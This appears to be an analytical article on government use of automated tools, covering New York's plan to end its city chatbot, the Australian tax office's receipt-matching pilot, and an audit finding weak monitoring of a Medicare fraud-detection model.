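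The Markup's *Mamdani to Kill the NYC AI Chatbot* (2026) reported in January that the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, planned to end the city's chatbot and put its cost at around half a million dollars. His office had not yet set a date for taking it offline. City & State's *Mamdani's government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) reports that Mamdani called the chatbot "functionally unusable" while blaming Adams for a $12 billion budget gap. He acknowledged that closing it would hardly reduce the gap. The chatbot's poor answers contributed to the decision, but so did a change of government and an argument about money, and a city can't rely on either of those to remove a faulty tool.

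### From pilot to service

Since 2021, the Australian tax office has been piloting a tool that reads receipts and invoices and matches them to claims for work expenses. ANAO reports that a draft evaluation from 2022 found that the tool did not significantly reduce processing times. By July 2024, the tax office had not completed a newer evaluation of them. In 2026, Watson and Fish both said the tool saves officers time, but neither gave a measurement. The tool may have improved a great deal since 2022, and the tax office could test this by timing officers with and without it on similar cases.

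The words "pilot" and "production" can also be misleading about how much an agency uses a tool. The tax office put another model for work expenses into production in June 2022, but only so that two case officers could comment on its outputs. It has not used the model to decide any cases. By contrast, anyone could ask New York's "pilot" a legal question. The number of people a tool affects is therefore a better guide than its official status to how much monitoring it needs.

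Australia's health department moved an AI fraud model into regular use without setting up proper monitoring, according to an Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) audit published on 21 September 2026. From July 2024 to December 2025, the department used the model to find doctors and other health providers who might be making false claims on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It monitored the model informally and irregularly, relying mostly on comments from users. The department also found that staff had changed models in the fraud detection system without the required testing or technical approval. It did not finish documenting who was responsible for each stage of the system's development until January 2026, after it had stopped using the AI model.

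The department had rated the system as low risk, so its staff never had to answer the detailed questions about privacy and data that might have shown the rating was wrong. In May 2026, a draft privacy assessment identified high-risk factors because the system uses personal information to predict people's behaviour.

The model identified more suspicious claims than staff could check. The department used it to help create eight potential cases, worth an estimated $5.2 million. A preliminary analysis had suggested that the AI model worked well, but the department replaced it with a logistic regression, a simpler statistical model that flagged fewer providers. It did not compare the costs and benefits of the switch, so nobody knows whether hiring more investigators, or checking only the highest-scoring providers, would have recovered more money.

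The department doesn't count the new model, a logistic regression, as AI. It intends to use an AI model in the system again, and ANAO notes that it will then have to fix the gaps under the government's AI rules. But the logistic regression is also a scoring model, and its results can drift too. A doctor it wrongly flags could face the same investigation as one the AI model flagged.
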